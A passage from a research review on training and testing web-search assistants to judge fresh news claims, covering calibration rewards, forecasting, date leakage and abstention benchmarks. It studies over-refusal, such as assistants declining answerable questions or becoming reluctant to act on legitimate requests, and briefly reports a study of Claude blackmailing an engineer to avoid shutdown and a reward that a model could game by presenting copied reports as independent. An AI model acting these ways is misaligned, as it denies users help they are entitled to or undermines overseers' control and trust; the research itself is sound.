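Overwriting the old note also makes it harder for an agent to answer questions about the past. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues (*PACMI*, 2026), an agent that rewrote its notes in place answered only 42% of such questions correctly. Their system keeps the old note, marks it as superseded and warns the model when a question assumes the outdated fact. It got 99% of 300 questions right, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

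The system also flags other notes that depend on the changed one, such as a sales forecast based on the tariff pause. The evidence for this feature is weaker because the benchmark supplied the links between notes, which a real agent would have to work out, and turning the feature off raised errors only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes also recording which answers and actions each memory influenced, so that an agent can find them all if the memory proves wrong.

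The agent should then correct what it passed on and send the correction to the people or agents who received the claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, set up groups of five ordinary agents and one that promoted an invented claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept memories and published articles that the others could find. In tests with two small open models, silencing the promoter halfway through changed the share of agents who accepted the claim by less than one percentage point. With no correction, 84.4% accepted it at the end. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced this to 57.1%, and sending every agent a correction reduced it to 27.8%. The sales team in the tariff example should therefore get a second message, because they might never see an updated web page.

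## What training could teach a model to weigh fresh claims?

Instructions and safeguards can limit the harm from a model's poor judgement, but improving that judgement takes training. The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model answers the same question several times, a program or a person scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called a reward, and the model learns to produce whatever scores highly, which may not be what the developer intended.

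Researchers have used several promising rewards on other tasks, but apparently never to teach a model with web search how to judge fresh claims.

| Training signal | Where researchers have used it | On fresh claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that become known later | Forecasts of future events | No |
| Learning when to judge | Rumours in streams of social media posts | Partly |
| Rewards for abstaining | Factual questions with settled answers | No |
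| Artificial webs with planted falsehoods | Tests, and one training plan without results | No |
| Rewards for independent corroboration | Answers written from a fixed set of pages | No |
| Matched pairs of true and false claims | Only a loose equivalent | No |
| Human ratings that allow for the date | Evaluation of news answers | No |
| Written guidance | Ethical dilemmas | No |

### Scoring a probability once the truth is known

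Many fresh claims are settled within days. A developer can save the web pages that existed when a claim was new, show the model only those pages, and ask how likely the claim is to be true. Once the claim is settled, the developer can score the answer. The usual reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

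Squaring the gap makes honesty pay. Suppose 70% of claims with a certain kind of support turn out to be true. A model that says 70% every time gets a penalty of 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.49 when it is false, or 0.21 on average. Saying 100% would cost 0.30 on average, and saying 50% would cost 0.25. If a share q of the claims are true and the model says p, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

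The model can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so its average penalty is lowest when it states the true probability. If the error weren't squared, the model would do better by exaggerating. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, saying 70% would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while saying 100% would bring only 0.30.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and state its confidence from 0 to 1. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs of text, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. On similar test questions, the model was right 62.1% of the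 time, about the same as a model rewarded only for correct answers (63.0%). But its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3 percentage points instead of 37. On six unrelated sets of questions, the error was 21 points, compared with 40 before any training and 46 for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

Real events can supply the outcomes for training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and asked Qwen3-32B whether something would happen later. Once the answer was known, they rewarded the model using a logarithmic score, which also favours honest probabilities. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's average Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. Before training, it had done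 barely better than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let the model search for its own evidence during training. They used 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training cut the model's calibration error from 18.5 points to 12.8. The trained model scored 0.254, where lower is better, narrowly beating Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than either model, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The study is therefore better evidence that training improves calibration than that it teaches a model to weigh evidence.

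The trained model also searched less, 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues see this as discipline. The drop may instead come from the filter they used to block later information, which sometimes left the model with nothing to read and so discouraged further searching. A model may need to search more when a claim is fresh.

An outcome score can also reward poor reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model had to estimate on 11 June 2026 the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, reasoned about what he would do after winning that election, and answered 20%. The question resolved as "no", so the forecast scored well even though the reasoning was nearly two years out of date.

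Forecasting also uses different skills from judging fresh claims. Knowing how often governments fall helps someone predict whether one will fall next month, but judging a report that one fell this morning depends more on how the reporter found out. Calibration, at least, seems to transfer between tasks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles, and its calibration also improved on general tests of facts and science.

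Details of the training procedure can undo the benefits of a score that rewards honest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that a common step, dividing the rewards for each question by their spread, can make a model overconfident when outcomes are partly random. Turtel and colleagues left this step out, as did Chandak and colleagues. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early.

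### Keeping later information out

Outcome training works only if the saved pages contain nothing from after the cutoff, and a search engine's date filter can't ensure that. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each of about 390 forecasting questions opened. At least one page contained a major leak of later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. On 93 questions with such giveaways, the Brier score of the model gpt-oss-120b improved from 0.24 when it read only clean pages to 0.11 when it read only pages with major leaks, including the giveaways.

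Some of the pages had changed since their listed date, and others had the wrong date. Some showed old articles next to a box of current headlines. A page could also reveal the answer by what it left out. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. The order of the results can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that ranked pages about US politics highly, although the phrase took on its political meaning only in January 2021.

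Leaked answers make a model look better than it is in a test, and in training they can make it worse by teaching it to look for giveaways. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected for training contained the answer in their text. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting.

Fresh claims need much tighter cutoffs than forecasts. As a precaution, Chandak and colleagues used no articles from the last month before a question resolved, but that rule would leave nothing to read about a claim that is two hours old. News sites also rewrite stories under the same address, so a developer who wants the 9 a.m. version has to save it then. Filtering the pages later helps but misses some leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter still stated facts from after the cutoff. If a model read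 ten such results per claim and the leaks were independent, about 13% of claims would have at least one leak.

### Claims that never resolve

A developer can score only claims that are eventually shown to be true or false. Turtel and colleagues discarded any question that their software couldn't resolve with high confidence. Doing the same with fresh claims could exclude many of them, since nearly a third of the Twitter rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues studied were never verified. Those unverified rumours may also differ from the rest.

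Collecting the outcomes too early adds another bias. In the earlier illustration with 60 true claims and 40 false ones, checkers resolved half of the remaining true claims every 2 hours and half of the remaining false ones every 14. After six hours, a developer would have outcomes for about 52 true claims and 10 false ones. The training set would be 84% true instead of 60%, and the model would learn to trust new claims too much. A set taken from fact-checkers' archives would have the opposite bias, because fact-checkers choose stories that look doubtful.

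One possible remedy, which nobody seems to have tried, is to keep the unresolved claims and ask the model for three probabilities: that somebody will confirm the claim within a month, that somebody will refute it, and that it will still be open. A three-outcome version of the Brier score also rewards honest answers. The model would then learn which kinds of claim tend to stay open, but it still wouldn't learn how many of those are true.

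### Learning when to judge

The closest existing work to training on fresh claims teaches a program when to stop waiting for more evidence. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses social media posts about a claim, in chronological order. After each post, a small program either waits for the next one or passes all the posts so far to a language model, which decides whether the claim is a rumour.

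To train the program, the researchers recorded the language model's guess after every post and compared it with the known answer. The program learned to imitate two patterns: stopping at the first correct guess, and stopping at the point from which the guess stayed correct. It also learned to avoid a third pattern, in which the model settled on a wrong answer. On four datasets, this method was faster and more accurate than earlier ones.

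The language model itself received no training, however, and it couldn't search the web or say that the evidence was insufficient. The first pattern also rewards lucky guesses. A model that guesses right from one uninformative post looks like a good example, because the researchers picked the stopping point after seeing the answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never does worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests should instead state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

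p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The same rule applies to an agent deciding whether to act on a claim, with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t).

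Kalai and colleagues point out that web search doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

Other researchers have used such penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method is meant to let one model follow different confidence targets. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to answers based on retrieved documents, which is closer to what a search-connected assistant does, and is also meant to discourage unnecessary abstention.

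Telling a model about the penalty may not work. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models rightly kept their stated confidence about the same as the penalty rose, but they went on answering when they should have abstained. Even a model that follows the rule perfectly may misjudge its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about an equivalent reward.

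For fresh claims, misjudging this could teach a model to refuse every time. Suppose 60% of the claims in training are true, the threshold is 75%, and the model can't yet distinguish good evidence from bad. Calling every claim true would lose an average of 0.6 points per claim, and calling every claim false would lose more, so the model does best by always saying "I don't know". If it could separate the half that are 90% likely to be true from the half that are 30% likely, it would earn an average of 0.6 points per claim in the first half by calling those claims true. But once the model has stopped answering, it makes few attempts from which it could learn to tell the two halves apart.

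Chandak and colleagues saw something similar on hard forecasting questions. They first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, which gives a guess with a 10% chance of being right only 0.01 points on average, even if the model correctly states its confidence as 10%. The model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Adding an extra point for each right answer cut this to about 4% and improved accuracy.

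The three-way scoring also has no category for an answer like "One local paper reports this, and the company hasn't replied", which may be the best answer available. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every useful answer.

### Practising on planted falsehoods

An artificial web could give a model practice in weighing sources, because its designer knows which articles are false. Shah and Ozgur built theirs as a test, but a developer could train models in similar webs. Their paper lists several clues that a model could use. A true claim has support from several independent articles, while a false one usually appears in a single place, with citations to studies that no other page mentions. Some sites are also wrong more often than others.

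In *MetaResearcher*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on a simulated web that changes over time. For example, a preprint might report a finding, a correction might withdraw it, and a later study might confirm it with caveats. The search engine would show the model only what existed on a simulated date. The researchers would also add false articles in the style of respected sources, including some with only a few false paragraphs. This design addresses the problem of fresh claims more closely than any other described here, but the paper reports no results.

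An artificial web can easily teach the wrong lesson. If one false article always contradicts four true ones, a model can succeed by believing the majority. It would fail on the Chinese cargo plane story, where newspapers repeated the same mistake, and on the Riemann hypothesis the day after a proof came out. If the false article always comes first in the search results, the model may just learn to distrust the first result. The artificial web should therefore include some lone early reports that turn out to be true and some widely repeated ones that turn out to be false.

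Planted articles may also be recognisable by their style. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they added documents to real search results in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They matched the new documents to the surrounding pages, put them in random positions and added the same number whatever the correct grade was.

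### Rewarding independent sources

Zhao and colleagues used these documents to develop a reward for independent corroboration. They had examined 256 answers that had passed a correctness check, all from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. In a third of them, the assistant had cited several pages that did not provide independent support. A reward based only on correctness would give these answers full marks.

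Researchers trained a small model to grade answers using six questions. (1) Does the main claim have a citation? (2) Do at least two cited pages support it? (3) Do those pages go back to independent sources? (4) Does the answer identify any disagreement between the pages? (5) Does it report the agreement or disagreement fairly? (6) If the pages disagree, does it weigh the sources sensibly? The grade is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. After Qwen3-8B was trained with this grade as its reward, its average grade on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

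Much of the gain came from basic citation. Training cut the number of answers that failed the first question from 186 to 20. Among the answers that reached the question about independence, the share that failed it fell less, from 43% to 35%. Some may have failed because the pages contained no second independent source. The model had to work from the pages it was given, so the experiment can't show whether this reward would make it look for better ones. The reward also didn't depend on whether the answer was true.

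The grading would have to change for fresh claims, because there may be only one original source. An answer that honestly relies on one source can't get more than 3, so the model has an incentive to present copies as separate reports. Zhao and colleagues recognised this risk and looked for grades higher than an honest answer could get. It might be better to give full marks to an answer that tells the user that only one outlet has checked the claim.

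*SOAR* (2026) describes another reward, given to search agents when their claims match the evidence they found. Its developers trained the agents mainly on Wikipedia and left the study of deliberate misinformation to future research.

### Pairs that differ only in their evidence

Training on pairs of fresh claims that differ mainly in their evidence could also teach a model to look at that evidence. One such pair would be the false report of 7 April 2025 that tariffs would be paused and the true report of a pause two days later. The two reports are so similar in subject, wording and date that the model has to check whether the White House had confirmed them.

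A model can't do well on such pairs by trusting or doubting everything. If it gives both claims the same probability, its best choice is 50%, for an average Brier score of 0.25. If it gives the true claim 80% and the false one 20%, it scores 0.04.

Apparently nobody has trained a model on matched fresh claims. Damani and colleagues came closest by training on questions with missing paragraphs, where the right level of confidence depended on what the text still contained. The *MetaResearcher* paper also mentions persuasion-balanced training, which teaches models when to accept and when to resist a persuasive argument in a debate.

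Training only on pairs would teach a model to start from even odds, because half of the claims would be false. Suppose that 95% of the recent claims users ask about are true, and that the evidence for one of them multiplies the odds by 4. The odds rise from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1, so the claim is about 99% likely to be true. A model that started from even odds would estimate 80%. Developers would therefore need to mix in examples with true and false claims in their natural proportions.

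### Raters who already know what happened

Developers also train assistants on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and the timing of these judgements matters for fresh claims. Suppose an assistant says that one newspaper has reported a minister's resignation but the minister's office hasn't confirmed it. A week later, everyone knows that the minister resigned. A rater may then prefer an answer that just said the minister had resigned, even though the cautious answer correctly described the evidence at the time.

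If 70% of reports that are only days old prove true, raters who know the outcomes may prefer a flat "Yes" to "70% likely" 70% of the time, and the model will learn to say "Yes" every time. Counting preferences also leaves out how much harm the false reports do. The Brier score relies on known outcomes too, but it penalises confident mistakes so heavily that answering "70% likely" scores best over many claims.

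*NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about news, tells raters when each answer was written so that they can judge it by the information available at the time. This helps, but raters can't forget what they know, and a web search may show them pages published later. They mark a statement as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark it as true otherwise, even when the evidence is ambiguous. Using this rule as a training reward for fresh claims would encourage a model to repeat rumours that nobody had yet refuted.

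*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training forecasters, uses an AI judge that sees only articles from before the outcome and decides whether a competent forecaster could form a calibrated belief from them. Developers could likewise show human raters only the pages the assistant had seen and ask whether those pages justified its confidence. Raters might still favour whatever sounded plausible, so developers should compare the ratings with later outcomes.

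### Telling the model that its knowledge is out of date

A model needs, among other things, information about its situation. A developer could write guidance explaining that the model's training data ends months before anyone uses it, that the date in its instructions is real, and that search results will mention people and events missing from that data. This guidance could go in the instructions or be taught in training. Instructions alone may not be enough. When van Adrichem and colleagues told small models a different year, the models usually repeated it when asked but hardly changed their use of tense.

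The best evidence on teaching a model principles comes from work on a different problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also included more of Claude's reasoning about its values.

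Principles also carried over to situations unlike those in training. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

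For fresh claims, this suggests showing a model good answers and also explaining why a copied report adds no evidence. But a model could learn this principle and still fail to recognise a copy. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught new knowledge better than conversations did, so documents may be a good way to teach a model the facts about its cutoff. The study didn't test judgements about news, and the researchers don't fully understand why their methods worked. They also say these methods can't replace good rewards.

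Guidance can also go too far. A model that has learned to expect surprises might believe a report that the president had died of rabies. The guidance should say that a surprising report is a reason to search further, and that surprise alone doesn't show whether the report is true.

### Learning to doubt whatever is recent

The main danger with all of these methods is that a model learns to doubt claims just because they are recent. Reading a date is much easier than finding out who checked a claim, and the date may predict the answer quite well in a poorly chosen training set.

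Suppose half of the training claims are old and 95% of those are true. The other half are recent, but only 40% are true because the developer took them from collections of rumours. A model that gave every claim the same probability would do best with 67.5%, for an average penalty of 0.22. A model that used only the dates could give old claims 95% and recent ones 40%, and cut the average penalty to 0.14 without examining any evidence. If 95% of the recent claims that real users asked about were true, that model would still give them 40%. Its average penalty on them would be 0.35, worse than if it gave each one 50%.

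A model with this habit might tell users that real events hadn't happened, or attach a warning to every recent story. Gemini 3 behaved much like this when it rejected articles from 2025, though the cause isn't public. Some models already have a poor sense of the date. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future.

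A model trained mostly on newspaper reports that proved true could learn the opposite shortcut of believing anything in a newspaper, and would then accept the cargo plane story.

Training sets should include many well-checked events from after the model's cutoff, so that the model doesn't learn to doubt claims just because their dates are recent. Developers can collect these events easily from ordinary news.

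Developers could also test for the shortcut directly in an artificial web by moving every date in an example back three years, including the current date in the instructions. The claim would still be three hours old and the evidence would be unchanged, so the model's answer should stay about the same. If the model trusts the claim more when the date falls before its training cutoff, it is reacting to the year, and developers could reduce its reward when this happens. No published experiment appears to have tried this on fresh claims.

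## How can this be tested without rewarding an assistant that always declines?

A developer who has trained an assistant to weigh fresh claims can't tell whether its judgement has improved just by counting how often it repeats falsehoods, because an assistant that refuses every question repeats none.

Suppose a tester gives four assistants 200 claims that are only days old, 100 true and 100 false. One assistant affirms everything, one declines everything, and one says "50% likely" every time. The fourth says "80% likely" about 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, and "20% likely" about the rest.

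| Assistant | False claims it calls likely | True claims it calls likely | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | None |
| Always says 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Informative | 20% | 80% | 0.16 |

If assistants are scored only on how many falsehoods they repeat, the informative assistant ranks below two that tell users nothing. The Brier score ranks it first, with an average penalty of 0.16. The assistant receives a penalty of 0.04 for each of the 160 claims on which it leans the right way and 0.64 for each of the other 40.

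The silent assistant has no Brier score because it gave no probabilities. If the tester left out unanswered questions, an assistant could get an excellent score by answering only the easiest question. Scoring each refusal as a 50% answer would be fairer. The silent assistant would then get 0.25, the same as the one that always says 50%.

Many general benchmarks reward guesses over "I don't know", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists GPQA and MMLU-Pro among them. A test of fresh claims has to avoid this fault without rewarding an assistant that always declines.

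### Matching true claims with false ones

The simplest remedy is to include equal numbers of true and false claims and report the error rate for each. An assistant that denies everything then gets half of the test wrong. The true and false claims should also be similar in subject, age, number of pages and how surprising they are. If only the false claims were surprising, an assistant could pass by doubting anything surprising, and it would then deny real events such as the capture of a president.

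In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice when an answer cites an internet technical standard that a newer one has replaced. For each wrong answer, they made a correct version by changing the date in the question to one before the newer standard existed. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever date the question gave, so it would have looked like an excellent detector if tested only on the wrong answers.

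A claim's style can also reveal whether it is true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* used 240 false claims, all written by GPT-4o, and 40 true ones compiled from news outlets and official sources. The claims were similar in length and concerned the same events, but a model might still have recognised some of the false ones by their prose.

Even so, the researchers found a problem they would have missed if they had tested only false claims. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash the persuasion techniques common in misinformation and had it rate how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false, its ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false ones fell.

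A balanced test differs from ordinary use, in which most recent claims are probably true. Reporting the two error rates separately lets readers adjust for this. Suppose 95 of every 100 recent claims that users ask about are true. If the informative assistant kept its error rates of 20%, it would call 19 true claims unlikely and one false claim likely, so false denial would be by far the bigger problem for those users.

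The number of claims also affects how precise the results are. With 100 false claims, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Testing more assistants on the same claims doesn't reduce that margin.

### Telling better judgement from more caution

When an assistant starts repeating fewer falsehoods, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just accept less of everything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of true claims that an assistant accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then

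discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The informative assistant, with H = 80% and F = 20%, has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Suppose its developer tells it to be more careful, and it now accepts 50% of true claims and about 5% of false ones. Its d′ is still about 1.68, so it is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Only c has changed, from 0 to 0.84. Yet an audit of falsehoods alone would show a fourfold improvement.

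An assistant that accepts everything or nothing has no discrimination. Its d′ is zero once the tester adjusts the rates slightly, which is necessary because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models can judge claims about where a photograph was taken, uses these measures instead of plain accuracy. It points out that a model that always answers "no" would be right about every decoy.

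If an assistant states probabilities, testers can use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.80 for the informative assistant and 0.50 for the one that always says 50%. The AUC depends only on how the assistant ranks the claims, so an assistant that said 52% and 48% instead of 80% and 20% would also get 0.80. Its Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time, so a test should report both the AUC and the Brier score.

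A model's caution is much easier to change than its ability to discriminate between inputs. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, had models read a message and then rate the credibility of texts. With Llama 3.1 8B, three kinds of message, including one unrelated to misinformation, raised c (caution) by about 0.3 but changed the AUC (discrimination) by less than 0.005. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models.

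Kanaan and colleagues also tested what models do. They wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or changes of venue, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. A user then asked the model, which had simulated tools, to do what the notice said. When given a short warning about misinformation beforehand, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of the harmful requests, down from 29%. But it also carried out only 48% of the legitimate ones, down from 89%.

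These figures give a d′ of about 1.8 without the warning and 1.4 with it, a drop small enough to be chance. Caution rose from −0.3 to 0.8. By this measure, the warning made Gemini more reluctant to act but did not make its actions more discriminating, even though it improved the model's credibility ratings.

Training worked better. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the requested action for 249 genuine ones. On real scams and false claims that the model had not seen in training, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, while correct actions on genuine requests stayed at about 97%. That raises d′ from about 1.2 to 2.4. When the researchers didn't first ask the model to rate the notice, it carried out 71% of the harmful requests, and the result varied a lot between training runs.

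Researchers who study how people judge news already report the ability to tell true from false separately from the general tendency to doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardised difference of 1.12) and were slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones (0.32 on the same scale). An audit of assistants could report the same two measures.

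### Comparing assistants that answer different amounts

Suppose one assistant answers 40 of the 200 questions and gets 95% of them right, while another answers 160 and gets 85% right. The second may still have better judgement, because it attempted harder questions. To find out, a tester can rank the second assistant's answers by confidence and score only the top 40. If 39 of those (97.5%) are right, the second assistant is more accurate than the first at the same level of caution.

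Repeating this for every possible number of answers gives a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. An assistant that always declines produces no curve, and one that guesses produces a flat line at chance accuracy. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to classify a case.

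How systems are compared can change which method looks best. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared three ways of training models to abstain with a simpler approach, which trains a model only to answer accurately and then uses a separate estimate of its confidence to decide which answers to show. When the systems answered the same share of questions, the simpler approach had error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower. It also lets a developer change the level of caution without retraining the model.

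### How existing tests score a cautious answer

Suppose an assistant says of a new and false claim, "One local paper reports this, and nobody has confirmed it." That may be the best possible answer at the time, but existing tests would score it very differently.

NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) uses two failure rates. The narrower one counts only answers that repeat a falsehood, so a cautious answer that declines to debunk the claim would pass. It would fail under the broader rate, which also counts answers that don't debunk the claim.

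NPR's coders would probably have classed a cautious answer such as "Nobody has confirmed it" as muddled, and so as a failure. According to Huo, a reply to a neutral question had to begin with a "direct, accurate yes/no answer" to get credit for its opening, and this one says neither yes nor no. It would probably fail on its conclusion too, though it might get credit for its analysis. Meta AI's misleading answer about the fake magazine story was also classed as muddled.

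NPR asked three yes-or-no questions about each answer, one each for its opening, analysis and conclusion, so six of the eight possible combinations count as muddled. Publishing the three results separately would distinguish a cautious answer from a misleading one with a late warning. A bare refusal would fail all three questions, so the scheme doesn't reward declining. Demanding a clear verdict was reasonable for the claims NPR tested, which NewsGuard had already fact-checked, but it wouldn't be for a claim two hours old.

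A test of how assistants handle new claims could grade which way an answer leans separately from how accurately it describes the evidence. A cautious answer saying that only one paper has reported the claim would get full marks for its description if that were true, while a refusal would get none.

### AbstentionBench and over-refusal

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), is the best-known general test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Its more than 35,000 questions come from 20 datasets and include some with false premises and some whose answers have recently changed. The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average, and they often gave a definite answer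 after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

The benchmark measures recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are justified. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high. That was reasonable for the models they tested, but a model that always abstains has a recall of 100%.

F1, which combines precision and recall, only partly solves this problem. If half of the questions call for abstention, a model that always abstains gets an F1 of 0.67. A model that abstains on half of those questions, with 80% of its abstentions justified, gets only 0.62. *TIAR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also reports how accurately models answer, which exposes a model that always abstains.

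AbstentionBench is also a poor test of how assistants handle recent events. In one set of questions, it counts a question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the newest model's training cutoff. That suits a model working from memory, but an assistant with web search should look up the new answer, and it would lose points for doing so.

Another language model decides whether each response counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found it 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between the tested models' scores may not mean much. Its instructions, reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), include a field showing whether the tested model should have abstained. This field could bias its decisions on borderline responses, and a tester could easily leave it out.

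*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) directly penalises too much caution. It alters questions or their accompanying source text in 176 ways, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a key fact. Each kind of flaw comes in three strengths. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so a model that refuses has been too cautious. At the other two strengths, the model should refuse and give the right reason.

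GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. It would have ranked among the best on a test containing only flawed texts. Claude Sonnet 4 refused for the right reason in 73% of cases with one document but only 36% with several. This drop matters for news, because an assistant usually has to reconcile several pages.

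Recording why an assistant refused would help with fresh claims too, because it may decline either because the evidence is weak or because the pages describe something violent. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested harmless questions accompanied by retrieved texts, some with harmful content. Putting one harmful text between two harmless ones doubled the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B. An assistant that reacts this way might refuse to say whether a road had reopened after a bombing, and a tester could mistake the refusal for careful handling of uncertain news.

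### Tests that use current news

Old questions become easier as newer models learn the answers in training. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) avoids this by using new questions every quarter. Its first release tested models on events from November and December 2025 and put older events into a training set. Each question draws on several articles, and a model may run five searches and open five pages. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model and its search budget, so the test separates strong systems from weak ones.

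It doesn't test judgement about unconfirmed reports, though. Zhang and colleagues drew mostly on about 100 reputable outlets and excluded questions whose answers might change, so an assistant that believed everything it read in those outlets could do very well.

Another weakness of most tests is that they tell the assistant what to look up. *BlindToChange* (2026) uses direct questions about facts that have changed since a model's cutoff, and indirect ones that depend on the change without asking about it. For fresh claims, an indirect test might be a request for help with a letter to a minister who resigned that morning. An assistant that writes the letter without checking has missed the resignation, even if it would have answered a direct question about it correctly.

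### The same question at four moments

None of these tests shows whether an assistant revises its judgment when the evidence changes. LiveFact comes closest. Xu and colleagues had models judge each claim at all three stages of the evidence, from three days before the headline to three days after. The right answer is "ambiguous" until the evidence is enough for a person to decide, and "real" or "fake" after that.

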